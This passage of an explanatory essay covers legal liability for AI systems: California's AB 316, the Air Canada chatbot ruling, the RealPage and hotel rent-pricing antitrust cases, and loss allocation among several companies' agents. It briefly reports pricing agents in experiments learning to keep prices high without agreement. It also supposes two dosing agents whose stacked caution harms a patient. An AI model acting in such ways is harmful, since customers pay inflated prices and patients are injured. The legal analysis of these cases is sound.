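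The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reported no known case of a defendant winning with this argument, but it cited an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, ruling that it was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

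California's AB 316 bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Business groups had worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting evidence about how an AI system worked, but the final text expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law does less than its supporters' speeches might suggest, because injured people must still prove their case and need as much evidence as before.

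### RealPage and the rents

The American litigation over RealPage, a Texas company, involved shared software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the government's allegations that the software collected private information from competing landlords, including new leases and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to their rivals. The government also alleged that rules called "guardrails" could override the model in ways that tended to push rents up, and that landlords discussed pricing at meetings RealPage organised.

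No landlord had to know what any other was charging, and nobody had to choose the level of rents in a city. The government nevertheless accused RealPage of designing its software to align rents, and the landlords of agreeing to use it while knowing what it was for.

In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement, and *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May that a judge had approved it. RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. It must let landlords reject recommendations, and any limits on price changes must apply equally to rises and falls. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. Most of these terms apply to things the developer controls, such as the training data and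 the software's features.

RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing in this settlement, according to Rico (2025). In a separate case brought by renters, 41 defendants will pay nearly $360 million under settlements that a court approved on 15 October 2026, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Robins Kaplan, one of the renters' law firms. The case continues against other defendants. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the settling companies deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. It does not list RealPage among those companies.

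These settlements do not prove that RealPage or the landlords broke the law. But the renters and the government easily found parties to pursue, and those parties could change how the system worked.

Cases like this are harder to win when rivals merely buy the same program. Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* compares two lawsuits over one hotel-pricing program, in which federal appeals courts reached opposite results. In August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit dismissed one group of guests' claims because the hotels had each bought the program independently. Judge Bea, who wrote the opinion, noted that an agreement among the hotels to follow the program's recommendations would undoubtedly have been illegal. The Third Circuit allowed a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels to continue. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, one important difference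 was that the hotels in *Gibson* often ignored the recommendations, while the casino hotels allegedly followed 90% of them.

Agents that learn to keep prices high without any agreement would be an even harder case because of how the law defines the offence. If two real shops used agents like those in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments, customers would know which companies had set the prices, but they might have no claim under a law that prohibits agreements. Lawmakers could change that by prohibiting the result or regulating how such agents are set up.

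### When agents have different owners

Suppose a hospital's AI agent halves a patient's dose of a drug because the patient is frail. It sends the prescription to a pharmacy's agent, which halves the dose again for the same reason. The patient gets a quarter of the normal dose and becomes seriously ill. Different companies made the two agents, and each agent took a sensible precaution.

In a 2026 article for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, Srinivasan argues that liability law is poorly prepared for outcomes nobody chose. Existing rules tend to assume that a person authorised one AI system with one known developer. But a coordinating agent may now divide a task among other companies' agents, choosing them as it works. No human chooses the combination, and the business that started the task may not know which agents took part.

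Srinivasan describes three legal difficulties. Rules about faulty components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance. Rules that make an employer or other principal liable for an agent's actions require someone to have authorised those actions. Courts can also hold several parties liable together, but to divide the loss they need to know what each party contributed. That requires a record of what passed between agents, and most systems don't keep one.

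Under the wording of AB 316, every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm loses the right to blame it, although Srinivasan also argues that the law does not specify which of several companies loses that right. The law has no rule for dividing the loss, which is a more serious omission.

The EU directive goes further by allowing an injured person to recover the full amount from either of two manufacturers liable for the same damage. The manufacturers can settle the division afterwards. But this helps only if at least one product was defective, and the makers of the two dosing agents could each argue that theirs worked properly. However, the directive also requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with the one in question. A court could reasonably find a dosing agent defective for not checking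 whether another agent has already reduced the dose. How courts will apply this test to agents that select one another is still uncertain.

Srinivasan suggests several ways legislators could allocate such losses. Suppose the patient's losses come to €30,000 and a court considers the hospital agent's developer 60% at fault and the pharmacy agent's developer 40%. If each developer pays only its own share and the pharmacy agent's developer is bankrupt, the patient receives €18,000. If either can be made to pay everything, the patient receives the full €30,000, but the hospital agent's developer must also cover the other's €12,000. A third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give that developer a reason to be careful about which other agents its agent can call on.

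Srinivasan also wants the law to require a record of every handover between agents, including each agent's instructions, output and developer. In the EU, this would also affect who has to prove what, because according to the directive's explanatory notes, courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging equipment required by law. A developer could then no longer benefit from failing to keep records.
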